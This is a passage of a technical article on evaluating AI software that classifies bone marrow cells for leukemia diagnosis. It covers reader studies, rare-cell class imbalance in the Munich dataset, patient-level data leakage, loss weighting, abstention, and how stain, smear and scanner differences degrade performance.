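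At patient level, the most useful figures are sensitivity and specificity at a clinical threshold. Sensitivity is the share of patients truly at or above the threshold whom the test puts there, and specificity is the share truly below it whom the test puts below it. In the comparison of 200-cell and 500-cell counts, 20 patients had at least 20% blasts by the longer count, and the shorter count found 19 of them, for a sensitivity of 95%. With only 20 such patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 76% to 99%. The overall accuracy of 99% is less solid than it sounds because it comes mostly from patients with few blasts. Norouziani and colleagues list one marketed system that agreed with the microscope on 89% of slides at the 5% threshold and 95% at the 20% threshold. These figures also depend heavily on how many patients were close to the threshold.

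### The hematologist with and without the software

Laboratories mostly intend to give the software to a hematologist, so the most relevant comparison is between hematologists who have it and hematologists who don't. Wu and colleagues instead tested people against the program. A program that is worse than an expert on its own could still help by finding cells the expert would have missed, and one that is as good on average could do harm if the expert stopped checking its labels.

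In a reader study, several hematologists read the same cases with and without the software. In the usual crossover design, each reads half the cases with the software and half without it, waits some weeks to forget them, and then swaps. Random order keeps practice and fatigue from favoring one condition. The readers should include both specialists and people who do this work in ordinary hospitals, since the software may help the two groups by different amounts. The cases should include enough patients near 5%, 10% and 20% blasts to test the difficult decisions. But adding difficult cases means the study's overall accuracy won't match that of daily practice.

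The reference standard must come from people who haven't seen the software's output, because seeing the proposed labels can influence their judgments as well as the readers'. The near-perfect agreement in the Hamilton study is hard to interpret because the two hematopathologists judged labels that were already on the screen. A reader study should also record what the software proposed and what each reader changed. These records show whether readers use the output as a draft and correct nearly all of its mistakes, or leave most of them in place, in which case the final report mainly reflects the software's classifications.

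Suppose that hematologists classify 80 of 100 patients correctly without the software and 88 with it (again, invented figures). The gain of 8 might consist of 12 patients whom the software helped them get right and 4 whom it led them to get wrong. Only those 16 patients provide evidence about whether hematologists do better with or without the software. If it made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would still occur about 8% of the time, so even a study of 100 patients could fail to show whether the software helps. The 4 new errors should also be examined individually, because a wrong MDS subtype and a missed APL each count as one patient, but the missed APL is far more dangerous.

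## Why does the software fail most often on rare cells?

Cells that indicate APL are scarce in the images used to train the software. The strongest indicator is the faggot cell, an abnormal promyelocyte packed with bundles of Auer rods and named after an old word for a bundle of sticks. The best-known public collection of labelled marrow cells has 47 of them among its 171,374 images.

### The Munich images

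That collection comes from *Highly accurate differentiation of bone marrow cell morphologies using deep neural networks* (Matek, Krappe and colleagues, 2021). It covers 945 patients whose smears reached the Munich Leukemia Laboratory between 2011 and 2013. Specialists there aimed to label 200 cells per slide and sorted the images into 21 classes, including artefacts and cells they could not identify. In *From Data to Diagnosis*, Höfener, Kock and colleagues (2025) call the collection the closest thing the field has to a standard benchmark.

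The classes differ greatly in size, a problem known as class imbalance. The dataset has 29,424 images of segmented neutrophils but only 8 of abnormal eosinophils, which are typical of one genetic type of AML. The five largest classes contain two thirds of the images, and the seven smallest together contain 1,306, or 0.8%.

Matek and colleagues trained a network on 80% of the images and tested it on the other 20%. They did this five times, so that every image was in the test set once. These are some of the average results when only an exact match with the specialist's label counts as correct.

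| Class | Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmented neutrophils | 29,424 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Erythroblasts | 27,395 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Promyelocytes | 11,994 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Blasts | 11,973 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Basophils | 441 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Immature lymphocytes | 65 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| Faggot cells | 47 | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| Abnormal eosinophils | 8 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The network found basophils and faggot cells about as reliably as it found blasts, but its precision was much lower for these rare cells. It recognized about 30 of the 47 faggot cells, but it also put that label on about 145 other images. That is fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the other images, which would be an excellent error rate for a common cell, but faggot cells are so rare that five out of six of these labels were wrong. If such errors were spread evenly, about one in three patients without APL would have at least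 one false faggot cell in a 500-cell count.

The recall of 0.20 for abnormal eosinophils means almost nothing, because each test set contained only one or two of these cells. The standard deviation across the five networks is 0.40. Both figures would result if one network found all the abnormal eosinophils in its test set and the other four found none.

Errors on uncommon cells barely lower overall accuracy, the share of all images labeled correctly. A program that never used the seven rarest labels could still reach 99.2% on the Munich images, and one that missed 35% of the blasts but made no other mistake would reach 97.6%.

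Many papers therefore also report macro F1, the F1 score averaged over classes. In *Evaluation of the practical application of the category-imbalanced myeloid cell classification model* (Hu, Ge and colleagues, 2025), five pre-trained networks had accuracies of 83% to 84% on the Munich images, but macro F1 scores of only 0.63 to 0.67. Macro F1 has the opposite weakness, because it gives 8 abnormal eosinophils the same weight as 29,424 neutrophils. If the test set contains only one abnormal eosinophil, classifying it correctly or incorrectly can change macro F1 by almost 0.05, which is more than the gap between many competing models.

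### Neighbors and look-alikes

Rarity doesn't explain every weak result. Metamyelocytes had a precision of only 0.30 despite 3,055 images, because they are easily confused with the stages of cell development just before and after them.

Matek and colleagues therefore published "tolerant" scores, which count certain mix-ups between similar classes as correct, such as a band neutrophil labeled as a segmented one (the last two stages of neutrophil development). With this scoring, precision rises from 0.54 to 0.91 for band neutrophils and from 0.30 to 0.68 for metamyelocytes. These mix-ups are acceptable in most leukemia work because none of these cells counts as a blast.

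Tolerant scoring raises recall for blasts only from 0.65 to 0.69, so 31 of every 35 missed blasts still count as errors. Accepting any mix-up between a blast and a non-blast also hides a real error in the blast percentage, so the strict scores are the right ones here.

Some cells of different types also look alike. A small lymphoblast and a lymphocyte both have a round nucleus and a thin rim of cytoplasm. They differ mainly in chromatin texture and the presence of nucleoli, which are hard to see in a slightly blurred image. A monoblast with fine granules can resemble a promyelocyte. Outside APL, mistaking a monoblast for a promyelocyte lowers the blast count, because only the monoblast counts as a blast. It could also raise a false suspicion of APL.

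The Munich labels have one class for monocytes and one for all blasts, but none for promonocytes, which count toward the blast percentage. A program trained on these labels therefore cannot report promonocytes. Hu and colleagues note that classification schemes usually leave promonocytes out because people often misjudge them.

The four most common confusions of a newer classifier trained on the Munich images were between neighboring stages (segmented and band neutrophils, myelocytes and promyelocytes, in both directions). They account for 1,089 images, only about a quarter of the roughly 4,000 errors that its scores imply. These confusions alone are too few to establish the claim in *CytoDINO* (Muminov and Pham, 2025), which developers often make about their own software, that the remaining mistakes are mostly harmless slips between neighboring stages.

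*HemaHier* (Bozorgpour, Schüffler and colleagues, 2026) measured whether another model's errors were mostly between neighboring classes. The model mislabelled 12.6% of the Munich images, and in two thirds of those cases it chose a class from the wrong lineage. Most of its errors were therefore not between neighbors, although some of the wrong-lineage errors probably involve artefacts, which belong to no lineage.

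### Training and test cells from the same patients

Another reason to be careful with all of these figures is that Matek and colleagues divided the images at random, regardless of which patient they came from. With about 180 images per patient, nearly every patient must have had cells in both the training set and the test set.

The researchers removed overlapping photographs, so the same cell shouldn't appear twice. But cells from one patient still tend to look alike, especially leukemic blasts. A network can do well on the test by recognizing features of patients whose cells were in its training data. This is a form of data leakage, meaning that information from the test set reaches the network during training. Rare classes are probably affected most, because a few patients with APL could have supplied most of the 47 faggot cells.

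*Automated bone marrow cell classification using ensemble learning* (Mehmood, Zubair and colleagues, 2026) reports that the public release leaves out patient identifiers to protect privacy, so later teams can't fix the split.

Nobody can measure the effect of leakage on the public Munich images, but studies of other cells give an idea of its size. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (Albzour, 2026) used a public set of ALL and normal cells that the paper describes as coming from peripheral blood. For simple classifiers working on fixed image features, splitting the data at random instead of by patient raised the AUC by about 0.04. These classifiers have little capacity to memorize a patient, so the effect could be larger for a fully trained network. On 28 new patients, Albzour's best network found 90% of the leukemic cells but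 also misclassified a third of the normal cells as leukemic. Other papers had reported nearly perfect scores on the same collection.

The effect can be much bigger. *EMFE* (2026), on malaria in peripheral blood, cites two studies that scored a model with and without a split by patient. Splitting by patient lowered accuracy from 98.6% to 95.9% in one study and from 96.9% to 78.0% in the other.

The Munich results are therefore best read as optimistic estimates for a new patient, even one from the same laboratory. (Matek and colleagues and Muminov and Pham also tried their networks on images from elsewhere, which raises separate problems of stain and scanner.)

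### What the errors do to a blast count

Suppose a share p of a patient's marrow cells are blasts. The software finds a fraction r of them, its recall, and wrongly labels a fraction f of all other cells as blasts, its false-positive rate. Out of N cells, it correctly labels r × p × N as blasts and adds f × (1 − p) × N false ones. Dividing by N gives the share it reports:

measured share = r × p + f × (1 − p)

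The earlier rule (true share times recall divided by precision) gives the same answer only if precision was measured at the patient's own blast share. The false-positive rate doesn't depend directly on that share, so the calculation that uses it is safer to apply across patients.

For the 2021 network, r is 0.65. Its precision of 0.75 implies that it labeled about 2,600 of the 159,401 non-blast images as blasts, so f is about 1.6%. For a marrow with 20% blasts, the software would then report 0.65 × 0.20 + 0.016 × 0.80, or about 14%. On average, its count would put AML at the 20% cutoff in the MDS range. It would report 33% for a marrow with 50% blasts and 3% for one with 2%.

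Missed and false blasts cancel out when the true share of blasts is about 4.4%. The software undercounts blasts above that share and overcounts them below it. Its average reading would reach 20% only if a patient had about 29% blasts.

Counting more cells doesn't remove this bias. If 25% of the cells are blasts, the average reading is still 17.5%. A 500-cell count would reach 20% by chance about 8 times in 100, but a 5,000-cell count almost never would.

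Because r and f vary between patients, a laboratory can't reliably correct the result by reversing the formula to p = (measured share − f) ÷ (r − f). The 0.65 is an average over all the blasts in the collection, and recall could be 0.9 in a patient with typical blasts and 0.3 in one whose blasts look like lymphocytes. If both have 40% blasts, the software would report 37% for the first and 13% for the second. Using 0.65 for r, the correction would change these to 56% and 18%, so the second patient would still appear to have MDS.

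The false-positive rate also depends on which other cells are present. If software mistakes one lymphocyte in ten for a blast, false blasts add one percentage point to the count in a marrow with 10% lymphocytes and four points in a marrow with 40%. Children's marrow and marrow recovering from chemotherapy can contain many immature but normal lymphoid cells that look much like lymphoblasts. In these same samples, a few percentage points determine whether the patient is in remission.

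### Showing the network more rare cells

The most common remedy is oversampling, or showing the network the rare images more often. Matek and colleagues rotated, shifted, stretched and recolored the training images until each class had about 25,000. For abnormal eosinophils, that takes nearly 4,000 altered copies of each original. The network can learn from these copies to ignore a cell's orientation and exact shade, but it can't learn what the next patient's abnormal eosinophils will look like.

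Training on equal class sizes also makes the network overestimate how common rare cells are. If an image fits a basophil five times better than a segmented neutrophil, a network trained on equal numbers will classify it as a basophil. But the Munich collection has 67 neutrophils for every basophil, so the image is about 13 times as likely to show a neutrophil. This is probably one reason the 2021 network had so many false alarms in its rare classes.

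Hu and colleagues trained the same type of network from scratch on the Munich images without equalizing the classes, and got an average precision of 0.66 and recall of 0.61. The 2021 network, which was trained with oversampling, had a precision of 0.51 and recall of 0.69. Other details of the training differed, but the comparison also suggests that oversampling raised recall somewhat and lowered precision considerably.

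CytoDINO uses a milder version. It draws each training image with a probability proportional to 1 ÷ (N + 1)^0.7, where N is the number of images in the class. Segmented neutrophils outnumber faggot cells by 626 to 1 in the collection, but by only about 7 to 1 among the images drawn for training.

### Making some mistakes cost more

Training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. Ordinary cross-entropy loss takes the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct class, and it weights every image equally. Since 47 faggot cells make up less than 0.03% of the images, learning to recognize them reduces the loss very little.

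Researchers can change the loss instead of the images. Focal loss reduces the weight of images that the network already classifies correctly with high confidence. In a common setting, an image classified correctly with 90% confidence counts for a hundredth of its usual weight. Class-balanced loss gives more weight to small classes. Cost-sensitive loss sets the penalty by which two classes the network confused, and label smoothing discourages extreme confidence. Hu and colleagues tried all of these with one network on the Munich images.

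| Loss | Accuracy | Average precision | Average recall | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 83% | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Label smoothing | 83% | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Cost-sensitive | 83% | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Focal | 83% | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Class-balanced | 73% | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.49 |

The gains were small. Class-balanced loss, the option aimed most directly at rare classes, raised recall by 4 points but cut precision by 21. Cost-sensitive loss did best, raising the F1 for faggot cells from 0.42 to 0.45 and for blasts from 0.80 to 0.81. The test set had only about nine faggot cells, so the improvement for that class could be due to chance. The F1 for abnormal eosinophils was 0 with either loss.

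CytoDINO weights errors by medical risk. Muminov and Pham started from DINOv3, a general vision model pre-trained on 1.7 billion images, and trained only about 8% of the resulting network's parameters. Their loss multiplies the penalty by 3 when the network labels a dangerous cell, such as a blast or a faggot cell, as a normal mature one, and by 1.5 for the opposite mistake. They also softened the training labels so that the penalty is smaller for confusing two cells of the same lineage than for confusing cells of different lineages.

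If the penalty is 3 for a missed blast and 1.5 for a false one, calling a cell a blast whenever the probability exceeds one third minimizes the expected penalty. This makes sense for an alarm, where a false positive only means that a hematologist checks the screen. It is wrong for measuring the percentage of blasts, because a threshold set to favor blasts will overcount them, and in a remission sample that could look like a relapse.

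CytoDINO still undercounted blasts. Its precision for them was 0.88 and its recall 0.86, so by the formula above it would report a true blast share of 20% as about 18% and one of 50% as 43%. That is far better than the 2021 network. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the penalties, because Muminov and Pham compared the complete system with other models but didn't test it without the penalties.

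### Newer results on the same images

The table below gives F1 scores from five studies that used the Munich collection. Each study either split the images without keeping each patient's cells together or does not describe keeping them together.

| Work | Average over classes | Blasts | Faggot cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matek and colleagues, 2021 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| Hu and colleagues, January 2025 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
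| Muminov and Pham, December 2025 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Mehmood and colleagues, June 2026 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Bozorgpour and colleagues, September 2026 | 0.78 | not reported | not reported |

The progress on blasts is probably real. Leakage affects all of these studies, so it can't easily explain the whole rise from 0.70 to 0.87, although larger networks may benefit more from it. The faggot cell results are much weaker evidence. CytoDINO found 7 of the 9 in its test set, with one false positive. The 95% confidence interval for this recall is about 40% to 97%, even before allowing for the possibility that several of the nine cells came from one patient.

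The perfect score in the fourth row isn't credible as a result on new cells. Mehmood and colleagues combined two networks and report testing them on unaltered images, but their results list 4,018 abnormal eosinophils in the test set, and the original collection has only 8. The test set has 84,000 images, which is 20% of an artificially balanced collection of 420,000 and more than twice 20% of the original. So it must contain altered copies, and copies of the same cell were very likely in the training set too. This would also explain why the rarest classes, with the most copies per original, scored 1.00, while myelocytes and promyelocytes, with thousands of real images each, scored about 0.85.

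Bozorgpour and colleagues built cell lineage into their classifier. The model estimates the probability of each lineage and of each cell type within that lineage, then multiplies the two. Adding this to a pre-trained network that they otherwise left unchanged raised the average F1 for rare classes from 0.39 to 0.59. When they also adapted the network to the Munich images, the method raised F1 only from 0.65 to 0.69, a gain smaller than the variation between the five test sets. Accuracy was 78% on a smaller collection of their own with many blasts and dysplastic cells, so diseased marrow still seems hard to classify.

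### Leaving doubtful cells to a person

Software can also leave a cell unlabeled when its confidence is low. Muminov and Pham report that CytoDINO was 99.5% accurate on the 67% of images for which its confidence was at least 95%. A hematologist would have to label the remaining third, or about 165 cells in a 500-cell count.

With a lower confidence threshold, CytoDINO reportedly labelled 93.3% of the images with 98.2% accuracy. Even if it mislabelled every other image, its overall accuracy would be 91.6%, which is hard to reconcile with its F1 score of 0.88. That score is averaged in proportion to class size, so it is normally close to accuracy. The benefit of abstention may therefore be smaller than reported.

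Abstention also depends on accurate confidence scores. Albzour points out that modern networks tend to be overconfident, and that a correction fitted on one group of patients may not hold for another. The software could confidently mislabel an unfamiliar kind of leukemic blast, and then nobody would review the cell.

A laboratory also can't calculate percentages from the confident labels alone. Suppose a 500-cell sample contains 100 blasts, and the software abstains on half of the blasts and 30% of the other cells. Even if every label it gives is correct, it will find 50 blasts among the 330 cells it labels, or 15%, when the true figure is 20%. The hematologist has to label the other 170 cells before the laboratory can calculate the correct percentage.

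Anomaly detection leaves the rare classes out of training altogether. *Needle in a Haystack* (2026) describes networks that are trained only on the Munich lymphocytes and then flag any cell that looks different. The test pooled the seven smallest classes as "abnormal". This approach avoids the shortage of rare training examples, but a normal neutrophil also looks different from a lymphocyte, so a usable version would need training on a much broader range of normal cells. Someone else would still have to identify the cells it flags.

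### Collecting rare cells on purpose

Finding more rare cells from more patients is the remedy that adds real information. Höfener and colleagues assembled smears from 246 children with leukemia and asked other German hospitals for cases of rare subtypes. They also searched the smears for rare cells outside the areas they had chosen for counting. At least two people labelled each cell, and all of a patient's cells went into only one of the training, validation and test sets.

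The team had to merge more than 50 cell types into 33 because several had too few examples. The F1 score ranged from 0 for immature lymphocytes to 0.95 for megakaryocytes. Among the classes with below-median scores, 43% had fewer than 100 training images, compared with 13% of those above the median. Rare cells may also be harder to recognize, so the shortage of training images may not fully explain their low scores.

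When Höfener and colleagues trained the same basic network on both collections, its accuracy was 87% on the Munich images and 73% on their own. The gap can't be attributed entirely to the stricter split, because the children's collection also has more classes, but it shows how much a score can depend on the test. The correct class was among the network's top two predictions 88% of the time, which suggests that many of its errors were mix-ups between similar cells.

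Deliberately collected cells are better for training than for measuring precision, which depends on how common each cell is in the test set. *WBCBench 2026* (2026), a competition on peripheral blood cells from 493 patients, keeps the natural imbalance in its images for a similar reason. A convincing marrow test would also keep this imbalance, use new patients, and report how many patients supplied each rare class. For APL, ten faggot cells from ten patients would be much better evidence than a hundred from one patient.

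## What happens when the stain, smear or scanner changes?

One laboratory stained all 945 Munich smears, and they were all photographed with the same equipment. A hospital that uses a program trained on those images will have different technicians, another batch of stain and probably another scanner. Researchers call the resulting differences between the training images and the hospital's images "domain shift". DeepHeme's average F1 score fell only from 0.89 to 0.85 at a second hospital, but other models have lost far more.

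### What varies from slide to slide

May-Grünwald-Giemsa and Wright-Giemsa are both Romanowsky stains. They combine blue azure dyes, which bind to acids such as DNA and RNA, with eosin, a pink dye that binds to basic proteins. How much of each dye a cell takes up depends on the recipe, the staining time and the pH of the buffer, which many laboratories keep near 6.8.

| What changes | How the cells look | Features at risk |
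|---|---|---|
| Buffer too acid | Pale nuclei, bright pink red cells | Chromatin texture |
| Buffer too alkaline | Dark and bluish | Nucleoli, color of granules |
| Staining too short | Weakly colored | Granules |
| Smear stored too long before staining | Blue-tinged | Color of cytoplasm |
| Thick or crowded area | Small, round and dark | Chromatin, nucleoli, nuclear outline |
| Very thin area | Flattened and spread out | Cell size, nuclear shape |
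| Poor focus or a weaker lens | Blurred | Auer rods, fine granules, nucleoli |
| Different camera or stronger compression | Shifted colors, lost detail | Granules, chromatin |

Some of these effects can make healthy cells look diseased, while others can hide signs of disease. Healthy neutrophils stained too briefly can seem to lack granules and look dysplastic. A dark stain can hide the chromatin texture and nucleoli that distinguish a lymphoblast from a lymphocyte.

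How the technician spreads the marrow also affects the image. A wedge smear, made by spreading a drop along the glass, is thick at one end and thin at the other, with the readable cells in between. A squash preparation, made by crushing a marrow particle, holds more cells from the marrow tissue itself, but more of them overlap or burst. Norouziani and colleagues note that coverslips on uneven smears tend to bend or trap air, which blurs patches of the image.

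Scanners also differ in how much of the slide one pixel covers. *VFM-SSL-BMADCC-Framework* (Zhou, Ran and colleagues, 2025) used marrow smears scanned in Chongqing at 0.1 micrometers per pixel. *A deep-learning algorithm (AIFORIA) for classification of hematopoietic cells in bone marrow* (Saft, Vaara and colleagues, 2025) used about 0.16 in Stockholm, and an APL study, *Multimodal AI reading of genetic complexity and residual marrow composition*, used 0.25. A blast 16 micrometers wide is therefore 160 pixels wide in the first set of images, about 100 in the second and 64 in the third. Resizing the images can make the cells equally large, but it can't restore detail the scanner didn't record. The usual rule is that a pixel should cover at most half the smallest distance the lens can resolve. The lens in the earlier example can resolve 0.45 micrometers, so a pixel should cover at most about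 0.22, and the common setting of 0.25 is slightly too coarse.

Compression can remove still more detail. On tissue slides, much of the saving in file size comes from the empty glass around the tissue. Smears have little empty glass, so compressing their files by the same amount discards more detail from the cells.

Color varies even within one hospital. When Zhou and colleagues compared 40 slides from the same Chongqing hospital, most pairs differed considerably in color.

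A change in stain could affect a patient's treatment. Suppose software finds 90% of blasts and mislabels 1.6% of other cells as blasts. It would report a marrow with 3% blasts as having about 4.3%, which is still within the remission range. If a darker batch of stain raised the false-positive rate to 5%, the same marrow would be reported as having about 7.5%, and the patient would appear to have relapsed.

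### When a network learns the hospital instead of the disease

Training favors any feature that separates the classes, even one unrelated to the disease. Researchers call a rule based on such an unrelated feature a shortcut. If every ALL image comes from a hospital with a bluish stain and every AML image from one with a pinkish stain, the shortcut "blue means ALL" will be right for every training image and for every image in a test set drawn at random from the same two hospitals.

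Zamora, Zuniga and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Vision Foundation Models for Robust Leukemia Cell Classification*, used five public collections of mostly peripheral blood cells. They trained a program to tell ALL from AML using 8,491 ALL images from one collection and 60,909 AML images from another. The ALL cells were originally cutouts on a black background, so the researchers pasted them onto pictures of a healthy blood smear and matched the colors to make the two sources look alike.

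They tried three pretrained networks as the basis for the program. DinoBloom was trained on pictures of blood and marrow cells, BiomedCLIP on captioned biomedical pictures, and CLIP on captioned everyday pictures. They tested each network on a random fifth of the leukemic cells, and then on ALL and AML cells from two collections left out of the classifier's training.

| Pretrained network | ALL cells found, random split | ALL cells found, left-out collections |
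|---|---|---|
| DinoBloom | 99.9% | 0 of 130 |
| BiomedCLIP | 99.7% | 0 of 130 |
| CLIP | 100% | 3 of 130 |

DinoBloom and BiomedCLIP classified every cell in the second test as AML. Their accuracy was still 96%, because 3,294 of the 3,424 cells were AML.

The researchers blame the backgrounds, which were natural in the new ALL images and the AML training images but artificial in the ALL training images. That is plausible, but the labeling may also have contributed. In the AML training collection, every white cell from an AML patient is labeled AML, including the normal ones. Lymphoblasts from a new source may have looked more like the normal lymphocytes in that collection than like the pasted cutouts in the ALL training images. Either way, the nearly perfect scores on the random split did not show whether the program could recognize ALL.

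The same problem exists in marrow, especially for rare leukemias. Collecting APL slides from many hospitals is the best way to get more promyelocytes with bundles of Auer rods, but if the normal slides all come from the developer's own hospital, the model can learn to treat an unfamiliar stain as a sign of APL. To avoid this, each hospital that supplies leukemia slides should also supply normal ones.

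### Tests on images from elsewhere

Matek and colleagues tested their 2021 network on 627 marrow cells from another group's collection, taken from 30 slides of 10 patients. Experts had assigned each cell to a stage of red cell or granulocyte development. The network labelled 247 of the cells (39%) as artefacts or unidentifiable. It put most of the remaining 380 in the correct lineage, though often at the wrong stage.

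Part of the problem may have been the size of the cells in the images. A Munich image is 250 pixels wide and covers about 22 micrometers of the slide. Nobody had recorded the pixel size of the outside images, so the researchers enlarged them all to 250 pixels, which may have made the cells too large or too small.

Matek and colleagues saw the rejections as a sign that the network could flag cells it couldn't classify confidently. But "artefact" is an ordinary class, so a program that doesn't count artefacts would drop these cells without warning. As with cells that software leaves unlabeled, the blast percentage would be wrong if the network rejected blasts more often than other cells. The outside collection had no lymphoid cells, so this test couldn't show whether the network still distinguished lymphoblasts from lymphocytes.

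CytoDINO appears to have done much better, but it was scored on only five broad cell types: neutrophils, lymphocytes, monocytes, eosinophils and basophils. Muminov and Pham trained it on the Munich marrow images and tested it, without further training, on a collection of peripheral blood cells called Raabin-WBC. They added up its probabilities for 21 marrow classes to get the five types, and it was 86.3% accurate. Its most common mistakes on marrow, between band and segmented neutrophils, disappear when both count as neutrophils. Muminov and Pham didn't give its accuracy on the Munich images for the same five types, so the result doesn't show how much accuracy it lost on the new dataset.

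None of the five types is a blast. The test shows that CytoDINO can recognize mature blood cells under another stain and camera, but not whether it would find leukemic blasts in another hospital's marrow.

Zhou and colleagues trained a system to choose the area of a smear and count its cells, using 40 slides from one hospital, then tested it on new slides from that hospital and a second one. Across 16 cell types, the average correlation with the manual count was close to 0.8 for 13 slides from the first hospital and about 0.73 for five from the second. The drop was small, but the second hospital used the same type of stain, and all five of its patients had lymphoma. A correlation across cell types can also stay high when the blast percentage is wrong. The system found an average of 3,042 usable cells per slide at the first hospital and 1,437 at the second, possibly because it rejected more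 of each unfamiliar slide.

Zamora and colleagues also built a program that only had to tell leukemic cells from normal ones. They trained it on four of their five collections (122,167 images) and tested it on the fifth, which has peripheral blood images of 130 lymphoblasts from ALL patients and 130 normal cells. This program had less opportunity to learn a shortcut, because three of the four training collections contained both leukemic and normal cells. It was 89% accurate with DinoBloom and 63% accurate with CLIP. The best version, which also compared each new cell with the most similar training images, reached 94%.

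This is encouraging, but 260 cells is a small test, and the collection doesn't record how many patients they came from. Half the cells were leukemic, a far higher proportion than in a remission marrow. The researchers had also left out immature granulocytes, which software has to separate from blasts in marrow, because the collections labelled them inconsistently.

### Is the stain or the scanner to blame?

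In all of these tests, the patients, laboratory and equipment changed together, so none of them shows which change made performance worse. The most detailed attempt to separate these causes used peripheral blood. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) fitted a simple classifier to the output of each of 15 pretrained networks, using 70% of the images from one collection. The classifiers had to recognize the same five mature cell types as in the CytoDINO test.

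Every network had a macro F1 of at least 0.98 on the remaining images from that collection, but the best scores on three other collections were 0.65, 0.70 and 0.45. A trainee can usually tell these cells apart. With one version of DinoBloom, the classifier labeled only 16% of the lymphocytes in one collection correctly and called 57% of them neutrophils.

Sharma and Tapadiva then tested whether the networks' output revealed which collection a picture came from. A simple classifier using that output identified the right collection 99.7% of the time and the right cell type 89% of the time, even with equal numbers of each cell type from every collection. They describe this as recognizing the scanner, but each collection also has its own laboratory and stain, so the classifier could equally be recognizing those.

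DinoBloom's results held up under computer-simulated stain changes but fell sharply on real images from another scanner. Either something other than color caused the drop, or the simulated stains were unrealistic.

Research on solid tissue suggests that changing the scanner can greatly reduce a model's performance. In *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*, Aubreville (2021) trained networks to find dividing cells in breast cancer, using 200 tumors and four scanners. The average F1 was 0.683 when the training and test images came from the same scanner, and 0.325 when the training images came from a single other scanner. *Mitosis domain generalization in histopathology images* (2022), from the same project, shows that a different scanner changes the depth of field as well as the color, and presumes that scanners matter more than staining and tissue preparation.

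That may not hold for marrow. Tissue sections are thin and even, and they are stained differently, with hematoxylin and eosin. A direct test would be to photograph the same leukemic smears on two scanners, then have two laboratories stain smears from the same aspirate and photograph those on one scanner. The spare smears often exist already. In Chongqing, technicians made five or six smears from each aspirate and stained only two for routine use.

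### Correcting or varying the colors

Stain normalization recolors new images to match a reference. The method that Zamora and colleagues used, named after Erik Reinhard, adjusts each color channel separately:

new value = (old value − image mean) ÷ image SD × reference SD + reference mean

Here SD is the standard deviation. The method is quick and needs no training, but it can distort pictures of single cells, because the mean depends on how much of the picture the nucleus fills. Suppose that nuclei have a brightness of 80 and everything else 200. If a lymphocyte's nucleus fills 20% of the picture, the mean is 176 and the SD 48. If a blast's nucleus fills 50%, the mean is 140 and the SD 60. After adjustment to a reference mean of 160 and SD of 50, the lymphocyte's nucleus has a brightness of 60 and the blast's 110, although both started at 80.

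Calculating the mean and SD over a large area of the slide reduces this problem, but a marrow packed with blasts will still differ in average color from a normal one. In the ALL and AML experiment, color matching didn't prevent the shortcut.

In stain augmentation, developers instead randomly alter the colors during training to make the network insensitive to color changes. Matek and colleagues separated each image into two dye components and varied the strength of each, a method borrowed from tissue pathology, where the dyes are hematoxylin and eosin. Romanowsky stains contain eosin but no hematoxylin, so the simulated changes may not have looked much like real ones. Muminov and Pham varied brightness and contrast by up to 10%, saturation by 15% and hue by 3%, and sometimes added blur and camera noise.

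Augmentation takes almost no extra work and is probably worth doing. It is unclear how much it helps on marrow from elsewhere, because neither team reported an outside test of the same network trained without it. Even with augmentation, the Munich network rejected 39% of the outside cells.

A laboratory can also calibrate its scanner by photographing a slide with patches of known color and correcting for any difference. This removes color variation caused by the lamp and camera, but not by the stain. None of the three color methods can reveal granules that the dye didn't color or the lens didn't resolve.

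### Pretraining on many sources

A more ambitious approach is to train a network on cells from many laboratories before it learns any labels. For *DinoBloom*, Koch, Wagner and colleagues (2024) collected more than 380,000 images from 13 public collections and used 12 of the collections for training. Two copies of the network, the student and the teacher, each received an altered version of the same picture, with parts of the student's version hidden. Training adjusted the student to match the teacher's output and slowly moved the teacher's weights toward the student's. The network therefore learned to give similar output for the same cell despite the alterations. This method, called self-supervised learning, needs no expert labels.

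DinoBloom's training images include peripheral blood from many laboratories but human bone marrow from only one. The marrow images, from the Munich collection, make up nearly half the total. Most of the other 12 sources are peripheral blood, including some from young Visayan warty pigs.

The collection left out for testing was also peripheral blood. Koch and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to labelled images from that collection and tested it on others, so only the pretrained part of the system had not been trained on that laboratory's images. The largest DinoBloom had a weighted F1 of 0.918, against 0.901 for an equally large general-purpose network. When the classifier instead copied the label of the single most similar image, the scores were 0.891 and 0.778. DinoBloom therefore helps a laboratory that has labelled some of its own cells, especially with a very simple classifier, but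 this test didn't measure how the system performs without local labels.

The advantage was larger on the Munich marrow images, where the smallest DinoBloom scored 0.857 and the general network of the same size scored 0.681. But DinoBloom had already been trained on other images from the same collection, so this comparison didn't test transfer.

Later studies disagree about how well DinoBloom works on images from other sources. It was the best of three networks in the leukemia test by Zamora and colleagues. In the comparison by Sharma and Tapadiva, one of the larger versions came first of 15 on the original collection but tenth on another, even though DinoBloom's pretraining had included that other collection. With larger input images it rose to the middle of the ranking, still behind a smaller version of DinoBloom and a network designed for red blood cells. The results may differ because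 Zamora and colleagues fitted their classifier to labelled data from four collections, while Sharma and Tapadiva used only one. If so, pretraining on many sources isn't enough without labels from many sources too.

Other teams have built on DinoBloom. One example is cAItomorph, which predicts diagnoses from peripheral blood smears. Its developers tested it on outside patients only for AML.

### Adjusting to a new laboratory

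The new laboratory can also adapt the software, most easily by using its own unlabelled images. Software can calculate the average of each feature in these images and shift the feature's values so that the average matches the one in the training images. This removes any constant offset that a scanner adds.

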